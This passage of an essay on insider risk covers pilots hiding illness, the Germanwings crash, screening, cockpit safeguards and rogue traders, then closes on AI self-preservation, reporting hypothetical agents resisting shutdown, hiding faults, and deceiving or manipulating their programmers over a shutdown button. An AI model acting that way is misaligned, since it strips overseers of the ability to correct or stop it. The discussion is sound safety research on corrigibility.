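He had to pay €60,000 towards his training and had borrowed about €41,000 to do so. If he had become permanently unfit during his first five years with the airline, its insurance would have given him a single payment of €58,799. That would have roughly covered the training, but he was 27, and it would have left almost nothing to replace decades of lost pay.

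He seems to have hidden the kind of illness he had more carefully than the fact that he was ill. His duty plan shows three days of sick leave in February 2015 and a week in March, so the airline knew he had been ill, but nobody told it about his mental state.

He may instead have hidden his illness to keep his access to an aircraft he already meant to crash. This explanation fits the last few days better than the earlier months, because in December he was still worrying about insurance for his future income, and the possible rehearsal that BEA describes took place on the morning of the crash.

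By the end the co-pilot put little value on his life, but he may have valued his career highly until very late. Shneidman thought that people with high standards are especially vulnerable when something blocks their progress. If so, the threat to the co-pilot's career may have helped make him suicidal.

### The price of honesty and the price of hiding

Suppose a pilot's career is worth C to him. If he reports an illness, he has a chance r of losing that career. If he hides it, he has a chance d of getting caught, in which case he loses the career and suffers an extra punishment F for the deception. Leaving aside his conscience and the benefits of treatment, he will hide the illness if

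d × (C + F) < r × C

Suppose his career is worth €1 million (C), r is one in two, d is one in twenty and F is zero. Honesty then costs him an expected €500,000, while hiding costs him €50,000. If his career were worth €2 million, the advantage of hiding would double from €450,000 to €900,000. As long as r is greater than d, raising C makes hiding more attractive.

"Harsher consequences" can also mean a larger F, which does favour honesty. But in this example F would have to exceed €9 million to change his mind, because he thinks he will probably never have to pay it. Reducing his expected loss from reporting is more practical. He would report if better medical rules cut r to one in five and insurance replaced 80 per cent of his loss, because reporting would then cost him an expected €40,000, but neither change would be enough alone.

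### What pilots tell researchers

A pilot who hides an illness from his employer has good reason to hide it from researchers too, so researchers often use anonymous surveys. For *Airplane pilot mental health and suicidal thoughts* (2016), Wu, Donnelly-McLay and colleagues ran one online from April to December 2015, recruiting through unions, airlines and advertisements. Of the 3,485 people who started the survey, 1,837 finished it.

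Of the 1,848 pilots who answered a standard questionnaire about nine symptoms of depression in the previous two weeks, 233 (12.6 per cent) scored high enough to count as depressed. Seventy-five (4.1 per cent) had thought in those two weeks that they would be better off dead or had thought of hurting themselves.

The first figure is less alarming than it looks. It is the share of pilots who screened positive on a questionnaire, and the survey included no clinical interviews to establish how many had a depressive illness. Wu and colleagues cite validation studies in which the questionnaire correctly identified 88 per cent of people with depression and 88 per cent of those without it. At those rates, 12 per cent of people in a group with no depression would still screen positive, and a result of 12.6 per cent would imply that less than 1 per cent of pilots were depressed. The true rate may be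 a good deal higher, because the questionnaire probably produces fewer false positives among people at work than among patients.

Later surveys have found even higher rates. *The Association of Sleep Duration and Sleep Quality With Depression and Anxiety* found that 23.3 per cent of Chinese commercial pilots had at least mild symptoms, and it cites European and Australian surveys in which about 18 and 17 per cent had moderate or severe symptoms.

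These surveys measure symptoms, and a pilot with symptoms is not necessarily hiding them out of fear. The evidence for fear is partly indirect. *Reflecting on the Germanwings Disaster*, a 2018 systematic review, found estimates of depression among commercial pilots ranging from 1.9 to 12.6 per cent. It suggests that anonymous studies find more depression because pilots who give their names fear for their careers. That is plausible, although the studies also differed in other ways.

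*Alcohol, Cancer, Neurobiology, and Aviation Safety* cites a finding by Hoffman and colleagues (2022) that pilots in the United States may put off medical care because they worry about their certificates. Another study by the same group found that military aviators often admitted to avoiding care for fear of losing their flying status. For *Mental health of airline pilots in France*, Percheron, Prouvost-Keller and colleagues (2025) anonymously surveyed 1,220 pilots through their national union. They note that pilots' mental health is hard to assess because pilots risk being declared unfit to fly.

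Anonymity removes one reason to lie, but the figures may still be skewed by who takes part. Pilots who care about mental health may be more likely to participate, which would raise the figures, while severely depressed pilots may be less likely to, which would lower them.

Some pilots may also fail to report an illness because they do not think they have one. *Barriers and Facilitators to Mental Health Support Among Airline Pilots*, a review of the research, notes that pilots tend to be overconfident about their own mental health and less confident about their colleagues'. Making penalties harsher or milder will not lead a pilot to report an illness if he believes he is well.

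### Evidence from telephone calls and toxicology

A US company that advises pilots on medical questions reviewed its calls from 1992 to 1997. BEA reports that 1,200 came from pilots whose doctors had diagnosed depression and recommended antidepressants. The US authorities did not then allow pilots to fly on these drugs. About 60 per cent of the callers said they would refuse the medicine and keep flying, and about 15 per cent planned to take it and keep flying without telling the regulator. The other 25 per cent said they would take sick leave, get treated and return once a doctor had cleared them.

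The calls are better evidence than a survey because these pilots had a real diagnosis and an immediate decision to make. But the callers were not a random sample, since pilots who had already decided to follow the rules had less reason to call, and nobody checked what the callers did next. Still, if even half of those who said they would keep flying did so, the rule was failing badly. It also gave depressed pilots a reason to refuse treatment that might have made them safer.

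Toxicology does not rely on self-reports. A 2003 study that BEA cites identified 61 pilots who had died in US civil aviation accidents between 1990 and 2001 with modern antidepressants in their bodies. Only seven had ever reported a disqualifying psychological condition, and only three of those had reported the drug. Six of the seven later told examiners that they no longer had the condition and were not taking the medicine. Some of the 61 may have started treatment after their last examination, but it seems unlikely that nearly all of them did.

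The study does not show that depression or the drugs caused any of these accidents. *Duty of Notification and Aviation Safety* comes closer to measuring the harm, estimating that unreported health problems of any kind in pilots contributed to at least 5 per cent of fatal US general aviation accidents in 2015. General aviation is mostly private and small-scale flying, where pilots often have no airline career to protect, so people must also hide illness for reasons other than fear of unemployment, presumably including not wanting to stop flying.

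### Attempts to make honesty cheaper

One reform is to let pilots fly while taking antidepressants, under close medical supervision. Australia began to allow this in 1987, and Canada, Britain and the United States later set up their own programmes. *Copycats in Pilot Aircraft-Assisted Suicides after the Germanwings Incident* lists four drugs that US pilots may take if they have been assessed by a specially trained examiner.

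The best outcome evidence comes from Australia. Researchers compared 481 aviation medical certificate holders who were prescribed antidepressants between 1993 and 2004 with a similar group who were not. According to BEA, the antidepressant group had 18 accidents and 113 incidents, and the comparison group had 15 and 131. Neither difference was statistically significant.

This is reassuring but not conclusive. With so few accidents, the figures are compatible with anything from about 40 per cent fewer accidents among pilots on antidepressants to more than twice as many. The study also did not measure whether the policy made pilots more honest. BEA goes further than this evidence when it says research has shown that such programmes benefit flight safety.

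Supervised treatment would probably not have allowed the Germanwings co-pilot to keep flying, nor should it have. The UN civil aviation agency's guidelines require pilots to be stable on their medication for at least four weeks and exclude anyone with suicidal thoughts or a history of psychotic symptoms. For someone as ill as he was, a more lenient system could have helped only by making him less afraid of being grounded.

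Peer support tries to make the first conversation easier. Volunteers, who are usually pilots themselves, listen in confidence and help colleagues find treatment. EU Regulation 2018/1042, adopted three years after the crash, requires airlines to give their pilots access to a support programme they can use without being punished for it. Germany already had the Mayday Foundation, which had been helping flight crews since 1994 and supported about 300 to 400 pilots a year. The co-pilot could have called it, but BEA found no record that he did. BEA could not get precise figures on how well such programmes work, partly because the programmes are confidential.

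In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has given its medical examiners more authority over some mental health renewals, so that fewer pilots have to wait for the agency to decide. An FAA committee on barriers to treatment made 24 recommendations, according to AIN's *Senate Committee Advances Aviation Mental Health Bill* (2026), and Congress is considering whether to make the agency respond to them. The House passed a Mental Health in Aviation Act in September 2025, according to AOPA's *House passes pilot mental health bill*. The Senate unanimously passed an amended version in late September 2026, so the House had to vote again, and the bill was still not law in early December.

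*Senate Passes Pilot Mental Health Bill* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the Senate version would give the FAA 18 months to update its medical rules and require it to review regularly whether pilots could use more medicines and treatments. The FAA would also have two years to carry out the committee's recommendations or explain to Congress why it had not. The bill would provide up to $15 million a year to train more examiners and reduce the backlog of cases. The money may matter as much as the new rules, since a pilot who expects to fly again may still hide an illness if he thinks the paperwork will take a year.

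None of these measures guarantees a pilot's income. The French electricity company EDF offers staff who run its nuclear plants another job at the same salary if they become unfit. Its doctors told BEA they were confident that the company would learn of any unfit employee, because the teams are small and people feel free to report that they are sick or tired.

At the French railways, by comparison, a train driver who becomes unfit may have to accept a lower-paid job and could in theory be dismissed. A railway doctor and an executive told BEA that the medical assessment rather worried drivers, but the doctor and executive too were confident of detecting anyone who was unfit. If managers are equally confident with and without guaranteed pay, their confidence is little evidence of whether the guarantee works. Nobody seems to have counted how many illnesses employees at either company report.

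Even full pay would not make up for everything a pilot loses when he can no longer fly. BEA points out that flying also brings self-esteem and social recognition, and an office job on a pilot's salary would not replace those. An income guarantee would probably help a pilot with a mortgage and training debts more than one who has wanted to fly since childhood.

### The case for keeping the rules strict

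Defenders of strict rules can reply that grounding ill pilots protects passengers whether or not it encourages honesty. A more lenient system may persuade more pilots to report an illness, but it will also let some of them return to flying.

Suppose 100 pilots develop depression. Under strict rules, 25 report it and stop flying, as in the telephone calls, and 75 fly without supervision. Under lenient rules, 60 report it, 50 of those return to work under supervision, and 40 fly without it. The lenient system has 35 fewer unsupervised pilots but 50 more supervised ones. It is safer only if a supervised pilot poses less than 70 per cent of the risk of an unsupervised one. This seems likely, given how similar the two Australian groups were, but nobody has a good estimate of how dangerous the unsupervised pilots are.

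Leniency could also weaken deterrence. This objection is weak for illness, because nobody chooses to become depressed, so punishing people for it can't make it less common. It is much stronger in banking, because a trader chooses to exceed his limit. Drinking is somewhere in between, because a pilot has more control over whether he drinks before a flight than over whether he becomes depressed. Still, a US programme called HIMS treats airline pilots for addiction and helps them return to work.

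A regulator could also be lenient towards illness but strict about hiding it. However, a severe penalty will achieve little if pilots do not expect to be caught. Canada, Israel and Norway address this by requiring doctors to report a pilot whose illness threatens public safety. In Germany, a doctor who broke confidentiality could go to prison for up to a year, and the exception for imminent danger was vague. The co-pilot had seen several doctors, at least one of whom suspected psychosis, so a clear duty to report might well have grounded him.

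But a duty to report might also have kept him away from doctors. Most of the depressed pilots in the telephone calls were already prepared to refuse treatment to protect their licences, and more would presumably avoid a diagnosis if their doctor had to report it. Such a duty looks better if it covers only severe cases and the pilot knows he will still have an income afterwards.

There is fairly strong evidence that fear of losing a licence makes some pilots hide illness. There is much weaker evidence that gentler rules make them stop hiding it, and almost none that such rules prevent crashes. Making it less risky for pilots to report illness still seems the better policy, because strict rules left many ill pilots flying and the limited evidence on outcomes of supervised treatment shows no obvious harm.

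### Data that would settle the question

Deliberate airliner crashes are far too rare to show whether a reform has worked. Even ordinary accidents are a poor measure. The Australian study would have needed about 900 accidents across its two groups to have a good chance of detecting a 20 per cent difference in accident rates, but it had 33.

The number of pilots who hide a condition is much easier to study. A regulator could compare prescription records with what pilots declare at their medical examinations, using anonymised data so that the research does not give pilots a reason to avoid treatment. Repeating the comparison after a rule change would show whether the share of undeclared prescriptions fell. The regulator would also need anonymous surveys, because prescription records miss pilots who refuse treatment.

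Airlines could provide an even better test by introducing income guarantees at different times. If fear drives concealment, reporting should rise first at the airlines that adopt the guarantee first, and most among young pilots with large debts. If having more to lose mainly makes people more careful, the guarantee should make little difference to honesty, and the pilots with the most to lose should already be the most likely to report. The US bill would be a good chance to collect these figures, but only if the FAA starts counting reports before the rules change.

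## Can screening and second persons do what stakes cannot?

A medical examination might detect an illness that a pilot will not report. If it doesn't, a colleague in the cockpit might still stop him. Either safeguard could work on a pilot who no longer cares what he stands to lose, but screening has to identify extremely rare people, and a second person has to act in time.

### The arithmetic of screening

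Suppose one person in a million is dangerous, and a test catches 90 per cent of dangerous people but wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. Among a million people, it will probably catch the dangerous one, but it will also flag about 10,000 harmless people. A person it flags has only about a 1 in 11,000 chance of being dangerous.

One in a million a year is a realistic figure for pilots. At recent rates, between one pilot in 50,000 and one in 20,000 will deliberately crash an airliner during a career. If a career lasts thirty years, the annual chance is between one in 1.5 million and one in 600,000.

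Even if the test caught every dangerous person instead of 90 per cent, it would still raise 10,000 false alarms. For even half of its flags to be correct, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than one harmless person in a million. The depression questionnaire that Wu and colleagues gave to pilots flags about 12 per cent of people who are not depressed, and it was not designed to find people who would crash an aircraft.

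A 90 per cent catch rate is also generous. In 2008 Lufthansa's flight school accepted 384 of 6,530 applicants, using ability tests, personality tests and interviews that could include psychologists. The Germanwings co-pilot passed, and became severely depressed a few months later. Specialists told BEA that nobody can predict the onset of sudden psychosis. Some disorders come in cycles, so an examination during a calm period may find nothing. A patient who wants to pass can also pretend to be well.

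The harm from false alarms depends on what happens to the people flagged. If each only had to talk to a psychiatrist for an hour, an airline might accept 10,000 such conversations. But if they had to stop flying for months while they waited for a specialist, pilots would have another reason to answer dishonestly, and the test would become less accurate.

The Aerospace Medical Association, the main medical body in the field, advised in *Pilot Mental Health* (2015) that in-depth testing of all pilots for serious mental illness at routine examinations was neither productive nor cost-effective. It wanted doctors to pay more attention to common problems such as depression, anxiety and heavy drinking, which are easier to detect and treat. Doctors could do this by asking pilots about their mood, sleep and sources of stress. According to Flying's *FAA Seeks Improved Pilot Mental Health Evaluations*,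 a committee that the FAA set up after the Germanwings crash left routine psychological testing out of its eight recommendations because it saw no convincing evidence that testing would improve safety.

### Closer review of pilots with a known history

The Aerospace Medical Association did recommend a psychological evaluation when a pilot joins an airline, and repeated evaluations for pilots with a history of mental illness. The repeated evaluations would produce far fewer false alarms than testing every pilot. Suppose 20,000 of a million pilots have a known history, and half of all dangerous pilots are among them. Testing only this group would produce 200 false alarms instead of 10,000, or 400 for each dangerous pilot in it. The true number would probably be higher, because people with a history of illness are more likely to have harmless symptoms that worry an examiner. The test would also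 miss every dangerous pilot who had no known history.

The Germanwings co-pilot's medical certificate carried a special condition, but it did not require regular psychiatric assessments or more frequent examinations. No psychiatrist or psychologist took part in renewing the certificate after 2009. BEA recommended that European rules require a follow-up plan for every pilot with a history of psychiatric problems.

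It is hard to say whether a plan would have caught him. His last examination was in July 2014, when he seemed well. A review every six months would have brought him back in late January 2015, after he had been complaining about his sight and sleep for weeks. A psychiatrist might have noticed more than a general examiner, but the co-pilot could still have lied. Closer review also discourages honesty, since a pilot who expects extra examinations for the rest of his career may decide not to mention a first illness.

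### The 1% rule

Some European regulators use the *1% rule*, under which a pilot should not fly if he has more than a 1 per cent chance of becoming incapacitated in the next year. The calculation, which BEA takes from the UN civil aviation agency's medical manual, starts from a target of one fatal accident in 10 million flying hours. Pilot failure of all kinds may cause at most a tenth of these accidents, and medical incapacitation at most a tenth of that tenth. Medical incapacitation may therefore cause at most one fatal accident in a billion hours.

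Most incapacitations do not cause an accident. At most a tenth of a flight is so critical that a collapse would be immediately dangerous. On an aircraft with two pilots, the manual also assumes that the other pilot will fail to take over no more than once in a hundred times. Simulator studies put the actual figure at one in 400. A pilot may therefore have a one in a million chance of collapsing in any given hour:

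10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹

A year has 8,760 hours, or roughly 10,000, so the limit comes to about 1 per cent a year.

The factor of 1/100 assumes that the second pilot is in the cockpit and that the sick one has only stopped working, as he might after a heart attack. But a pilot who wants to crash may fight his colleague for the controls or wait until he is alone. BEA therefore argued that the limit for mental disorders that could lead to a deliberate crash should be at least a hundred times stricter, or 0.01 per cent a year. The limit should arguably be stricter still, because the factor of 1/10 assumes that illness strikes at random, and a pilot who means to crash can choose his moment. Removing that factor too would lower the limit to 0.001 per cent.

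These limits are hard to apply to deliberate crashes. If the average pilot has a one in a million chance of deliberately crashing in a given year, the 0.01 per cent limit would ground only pilots with more than a hundred times the average risk. No doctor can tell a 1 in 10,000 chance from a 1 in a million chance by talking to someone. Heart disease is easier to assess because doctors have good data on how often patients have another attack. BEA thought that closer psychiatric review of pilots with a known history could probably meet the ordinary 1 per cent limit, but nobody had shown that it could meet the stricter one.

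### A door built against outsiders

If doctors cannot reliably identify dangerous pilots, the cockpit has to provide some protection. Cockpits were redesigned for security after hijackers seized four American airliners on 11 September 2001. International standards now require large passenger aircraft to have cockpit doors that pilots can lock from their seats and that resist bullets, grenade fragments and forced entry.

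The designers considered what would happen if both pilots collapsed. Crew members outside can enter an emergency code, which opens the cockpit door unless someone inside refuses. But the regulators assumed that any attacker would be outside. The BEA points out that they never fully considered a threat from a pilot.

On the Germanwings flight, the descent began about half a minute after the captain left the cockpit. Nearly four minutes later, the recorder picked up the buzzer used to request entry, followed by knocking, muffled voices and, in the last two minutes, violent blows on the door. The aircraft hit a mountain less than eleven minutes after the captain left.

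The same kind of door helped protect passengers from a pilot in March 2012. The captain of a JetBlue flight from New York to Las Vegas began to talk incoherently about religion, then left the cockpit and became aggressive. The co-pilot brought in an off-duty captain to help him fly. When the sick captain tried to get back in, passengers held him down, and the aircraft landed safely in Texas. The door helped because the sick captain happened to be outside the cockpit, since a locked door protects whoever is inside.

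The BEA considered fingerprint locks, a key for the pilot who steps out, and moving the toilet inside the secure area. It recommended none of them, because each would cost money or weaken the protection against hijackers, whom it regarded as the greater danger. That judgement is debatable. Since airlines strengthened cockpit doors, pilots have deliberately crashed at least two airliners and no hijacker has taken over a cockpit and crashed one, though the stronger doors may be what has stopped hijackers.

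### The two-person rule

A *two-person rule* forbids leaving anyone alone at dangerous controls. On an airliner, this usually means a flight attendant enters the cockpit when a pilot leaves. The attendant can be useful without overpowering anyone. It may be enough to open the door or, as BEA suggested, just to be there.

The two-crew cockpit rule was already mandatory in the United States in March 2015. Three days after the Germanwings crash, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended it to European airlines. Lufthansa adopted it at once, although its chief executive had just said it was unnecessary, according to Reuters' *In reversal, crash-hit Lufthansa agrees to two-crew in cockpit rule* (2015).

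Enthusiasm for the two-person cockpit rule did not last. Flight Safety Foundation reports that EASA left the decision to each airline in July 2016 and that Australia's regulator later relaxed its own requirement. German airlines dropped the rule in April 2017, and their association said it did not improve security and created other risks (DW, *Germany does away with 'two-person' cockpit rule*, 2017). Lufthansa's Swiss subsidiary stopped applying it on 1 May (Swissinfo, *Swiss airline stops two-person cockpit rule*).

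Travel Market Report's *Germany erases two person cockpit requirement* gives the German association's reasons. The cockpit door opened often and at predictable times, and an attendant in the cockpit could not help with an emergency in the cabin. The complaint about the door seems weak, because the door has to open anyway when a pilot leaves and returns, and the attendant can go through at the same time. Having one fewer attendant in the cabin is a real drawback, though it usually lasts only a few minutes.

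Critics also worried that the extra person in the cockpit might be dangerous. An EASA task force looked into this in 2015 and knew of no incident caused by a cabin crew member on the flight deck. The US regulator knew of none either. The added risk is therefore probably small, but so is the risk the rule is meant to reduce.

EASA changed its position again in *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026), issued on 18 May, which recommends two authorised people in the cockpit throughout the flight. EASA says it has seen no dangers from the rule that outweigh the risk of a pilot being locked out, either in countries that require it, including China and Japan, or at European airlines that kept it voluntarily. The recommendation is not binding. A national authority may let an airline do without a second person if the airline documents its risks and shows that other measures are equally safe.

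EASA gives illness as the main reason for the change. Its examples include a 2024 Lufthansa flight on which the co-pilot lost consciousness while alone in the cockpit. It says deliberate acts remain very unlikely. Illness is a sensible basis for the rule, because collapses are common enough to study. If Europe has about a quarter of the world's flights, fewer than one deliberate crash would be expected at its airlines since 2017, so the lack of one is not evidence for either side.

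### What a second person could not prevent

The rule would have made no difference on two flights where both pilots were already in the cockpit. On 9 February 1982 Japan Airlines flight 350 was 164 feet up and about to land in Tokyo when the captain pushed the nose down. The co-pilot pulled back on his control column, but the captain was pushing with both hands. The aircraft fell into the sea 510 metres short of the runway.

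On Royal Air Maroc flight 630 in August 1994, the captain disconnected the autopilot and flew towards the ground. BEA records that the co-pilot was present but could not counter his actions.

A second person has the best chance when there is time for help to arrive. At 164 feet a colleague has only a few seconds, and even a strong and quick one may fail. The Germanwings descent lasted about ten minutes, so an attendant who opened the door early would have given the captain several minutes to intervene. European rules already forbid pilots to leave the cockpit during take-off and landing, so the two-person rule mostly applies when the aircraft is high enough for a rescue. But the captain of EgyptAir 990 got back to the cockpit and still could not save the aircraft.

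A recent case seems to have ended better. On 30 September 2026, the co-pilot of a flydubai flight from Dubai to Tel Aviv allegedly stabbed the captain in the cockpit. Metz, Yamat and Marcelo (2026) report in *In-flight attack on FlyDubai pilot puts aviation security measures under fresh scrutiny* that passengers intervened and the aircraft, with 182 people aboard, landed safely in Saudi Arabia. In *Flydubai hijacking attempt exposes worrying gaps in aviation security*, Kent (2026) gives much of the credit to the captain's quick thinking. Israel says the co-pilot tried to crash the aircraft, according to *Israel to ramp up pilot checks after flydubai scare* (Cornwell and Plucinska, 2026). As of early October, investigators had not announced a motive.

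Israel plans stricter checks on pilots who fly into the country. Its former national security adviser Eyal Hulata told Metz and colleagues that a threat from a crew member had not seemed likely until then, which is surprising eleven years after the Germanwings crash. A pilot alone at the controls does not need a weapon, and it is much harder to screen crews for dangerous intentions than for weapons.

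### Checks on traders after Société Générale

Banks apply something like the two-person rule to their records. Under separation of duties, a trader needs either an accomplice or an inattentive colleague to keep a false trade on the books. Under compulsory leave, the trader stays away from his desk and the bank's computers, usually for two consecutive weeks a year, while a colleague does his work. In 1996, the year after Barings collapsed, the US Federal Reserve advised banks to require such leave for staff in sensitive jobs. The leave works best against frauds that need constant attention, such as false entries that the trader has to keep replacing.

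Position limits cap how much a trader or desk may put at risk. They work only if the bank measures positions correctly and enforces the limits.

The Swiss bank UBS had three and a half years to learn from Kerviel's losses. In September 2011 it discovered that Kweku Adoboli, who traded exchange-traded funds in London, had lost $2.3 billion through unauthorised trades. Prosecutors said he had been hiding trades since late 2008. He confessed by e-mail after an accountant repeatedly questioned him. In November 2012 a jury convicted him of two counts of fraud and acquitted him of four counts of false accounting, and the judge sentenced him to seven years in prison. Adoboli said he had been trying to make money for the bank and that colleagues had known about his hidden account.

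UBS already had limits and a separate operations department. The Financial Services Authority, which then regulated British banks, fined it £29.7 million because these controls had not worked. Managers let the desk exceed its limits without punishment and did not find out why its profits had risen so much. Support staff thought their main job was to help the traders. UBS's chief executive admitted that its systems had detected unexplained activity and that nobody had investigated it properly. Much the same had happened with the alerts at Société Générale.

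Kerviel's conviction in October 2010 also warned Adoboli of what he stood to lose. According to prosecutors, Adoboli had been hiding trades for about two years by then. He lost most of the money in the summer of 2011. Like Leeson, he may have thought it was too late to stop.

The UBS loss is good evidence that a bank can have the right controls on paper and still not be safe. It is weaker evidence against the controls, because the public usually doesn't hear about cases where a bank stops a trader early. A limit on cash may be harder to evade than a limit on reported risk, since exchanges require traders to put up cash for real trades.

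### What each safeguard assumes

These safeguards differ most in how much they depend on the insider's honesty or fear. Some would work even on someone who had neither.

| Safeguard | What it assumes about the insider | What else has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | He puts safety or his own recovery ahead of his career | He recognises that he is ill |
| In-depth screening | He cannot or does not want to hide his condition | The danger already exists on the day of the test |
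| Closer review of a known history | He was honest about an earlier illness | The examiner notices a relapse |
| Locked cockpit door | He is on the side of the passengers | The attacker is outside |
| Second person in the cockpit | Nothing about his motives | The other person is loyal and has time to act |
| Separation of duties | Nothing about his motives, unless he can recruit an accomplice | Colleagues challenge what they do not understand |
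| Compulsory leave | Nothing about his motives | The fraud needs his regular attention |
| Position limit enforced by software | Nothing about his motives | The records are true and nobody waives the limit |

Some safeguards don't depend on the insider's motives. Among these, a limit enforced by software depends least on other people's motives, because it can block a trade that a person might allow for fear of offending a star trader. Someone still has to set the limit and resist requests to raise it.

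An equivalent limit would be much harder to build into an airliner. Software that prevented a plane from flying towards high ground might stop a suicidal pilot, but it could also overrule a healthy one when its data was wrong. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after software responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. A bank can usually recover from blocking a good trade by mistake, but a pilot may have only seconds to override a bad command.

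## Artificial agents that do not value their own continuation

The people who train an artificial agent have some influence over whether it values staying switched on, whereas nobody can set how much a pilot values his life. *Self-preservation* is an agent's tendency to act so that it keeps existing or running. In this field, saying that a program values or prefers something usually describes only the choices it reliably makes, without implying that it has feelings.

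### Why many goals lead to self-preservation

People fear death for its own sake, but theorists expect artificial agents to avoid shutdown because an agent that is off can't pursue its goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gives the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play after someone turns it off, so it has a reason to prevent shutdown. Almost any other simple goal would give it the same reason. Omohundro admits exceptions, such as the goal of turning oneself off, but thinks they don't matter for most real systems.

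*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sets out a related mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Their agent can shut down for good or enter one of two rooms, which lead to further options. If the rooms offer four final outcomes between them, and the agent's goal is equally likely to favour any of the four or shutdown, then shutdown is the best choice only one time in five.

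In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) doubts that such arguments show much about real systems. An agent may have several goals, and one may be to respect what people want. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but drops it when told to. An agent might likewise prefer to keep working and still stop when asked. Omohundro's reasoning is sound for an agent with a single open-ended goal, but if the agent has many goals, the conclusion depends on what they are. Experiments have found resistance to shutdown in some language models but not others.

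### Death as a reward of zero

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) worked out what death means for an agent that learns from numerical rewards. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. The agents in the paper are mathematical ideals that no computer could run, so real systems may behave differently.

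An agent dies, in this model, when it receives no further percepts. The probabilities of all possible next percepts would normally add up to 1. Martin and colleagues let them add up to less, and treat the shortfall as the chance of death:

probability of death = 1 − sum of the probabilities of all possible next percepts

If a robot expects to see a green light with probability 0.6 and a red one with probability 0.3, the remaining 0.1 is its chance of never seeing anything again.

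The agent values an action by adding each possible percept's reward to the value of everything that would follow, multiplying that total by the percept's probability, and summing the results. The missing 0.1 of probability adds nothing to this sum, just like an outcome with a reward of zero forever. Martin and colleagues prove that the agent behaves exactly as it would if death were a state it could never leave, with a reward of zero at every step. The agent's attitude to death therefore follows from how it adds up rewards, and nobody has to program it separately.

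Suppose an agent can either continue for ten more steps, with a reward of 0.8 at each, or end itself now.

| Rewards | Value of continuing | Value of ending | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, between 0 and 1 | 10 × 0.8 = 8 | 0 | Continue |
| Every reward lowered by 1 | 10 × −0.2 = −2 | 0 | End |
| Every reward lowered by 1, including the reward for being dead | 10 × −0.2 = −2 | 10 × −1 = −10 | Continue |

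Lowering every reward by the same amount usually doesn't change an agent's choices. A task with a reward of 0.8 beats one with a reward of 0.3, and still does if both rewards drop by 1, to −0.2 and −0.7. But a dead agent receives no rewards, so the value of death stays at zero unless the designers set it explicitly, as in the last row. Zero is the worst possible reward on a scale from 0 to 1 and the best on a scale from −1 to 0. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and it has something to gain by living. If all rewards are negative, it chooses certain death whenever an available action leads to it.

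In the deterrence condition, p × v(S) > g, the agent's stake in continuing, v(S), is 8 in the first row and −2 in the second. Suppose misconduct would earn either agent 3 (g) and carry a 50 per cent chance of shutdown (p). The first agent behaves because it expects to lose 4 from the shutdown, more than it would gain from misconduct. The second expects to gain 1 from the shutdown as well as 3 from the misconduct, so the threat makes it more likely to misbehave. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) shows that even an agent that values continuing may gamble when it is close to ruin, because it ignores losses that fall after its own termination.

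Survival can also distort p, the agent's estimate of the danger. An agent never observes its own death, so if it is unsure about its environment, it counts each step it survives as evidence of safety. Suppose it begins with even odds between a world where it has a 10 per cent chance of dying at each step and a world where it has none. After surviving twenty steps, it gives the dangerous world a probability of about 11 per cent, and so puts its chance of dying at the next step at about 1 per cent, even if the true chance is still 10 per cent. Martin and colleagues prove that for one of their ideal agents this estimate goes to zero in the long run, whatever the true risk.

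A trader with a hidden account may become overconfident in a similar way, although he can read about traders who got caught. The effect applies only to risks the agent has taken. An agent that has never jumped off a cliff may still believe that the jump would kill it.

### Why corrigibility requires something like indifference

An agent may value its continuation, be indifferent to it or seek its end. Each disposition makes the threat of shutdown work differently.

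| Disposition | When people try to switch it off | Effect of threatening to switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Values continuing | It may resist or hide its faults | Discourages misconduct |
| Is indifferent | It lets them | None |
| Seeks its end | It helps them, or has already provoked them | Encourages misconduct |

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by its legitimate operators. Under the criteria in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a corrigible agent must also not deceive or manipulate its programmers, should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and must preserve the programmers' control over any new agents it builds.

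They study a simple case in which an agent pursues its normal goal unless someone presses a shutdown button, after which it gets its reward for shutting down. Suppose its normal work is worth 10, shutting down after a press is worth c, and the agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of a press. Its expected value is then 5 + 0.5c. Deceiving its programmers would cut the chance of a press to 10 per cent but reduce the value of its work to 9. Its expected value would then be 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c, so it does better by deceiving them if c is below 7.75. Alarming them would also reduce the value of its work to 9 but raise the chance of a press to 90 per cent. Its expected value would then be 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c, so it does better by alarming them if c is above 10.25.

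The agent leaves the button alone when c is between these values. This range shrinks as the agent loses less utility by manipulation. If manipulation reduced its utility by only 0.1, the safe range would run from about 9.8 to just over 10. A capable agent could probably find methods that reduce its utility very little, so c has to be almost exactly 10, where the agent is indifferent to the button.

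One could instead leave the incentive in place and penalise deception. Soares and colleagues reject this because the agent would still have a reason to look for deceptions the penalty did not cover. They consider it unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot. Bank controls take roughly this approach, since a position limit restricts traders without changing their motives. A bank has little choice, because it can't redesign its traders. However, Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements. Indifference alone would not meet them, because an agent that does not care whether anyone presses the shutdown button has no reason to repair it.

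In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) proved theorems suggesting that the difficulty is general. Agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the button being pressed, even when they must give up something they value to do so. One of those conditions is that the agent has complete preferences, so that if it has no preference between two options, any small improvement to one will make it prefer that one.

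*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes dropping that condition and training agents to have no preference between lives of different lengths, however good or bad those lives are, while keeping ordinary preferences between lives of the same length. Improving one option need not create a preference where there was none. For example, a person may choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always prefer mint with chips to plain mint.

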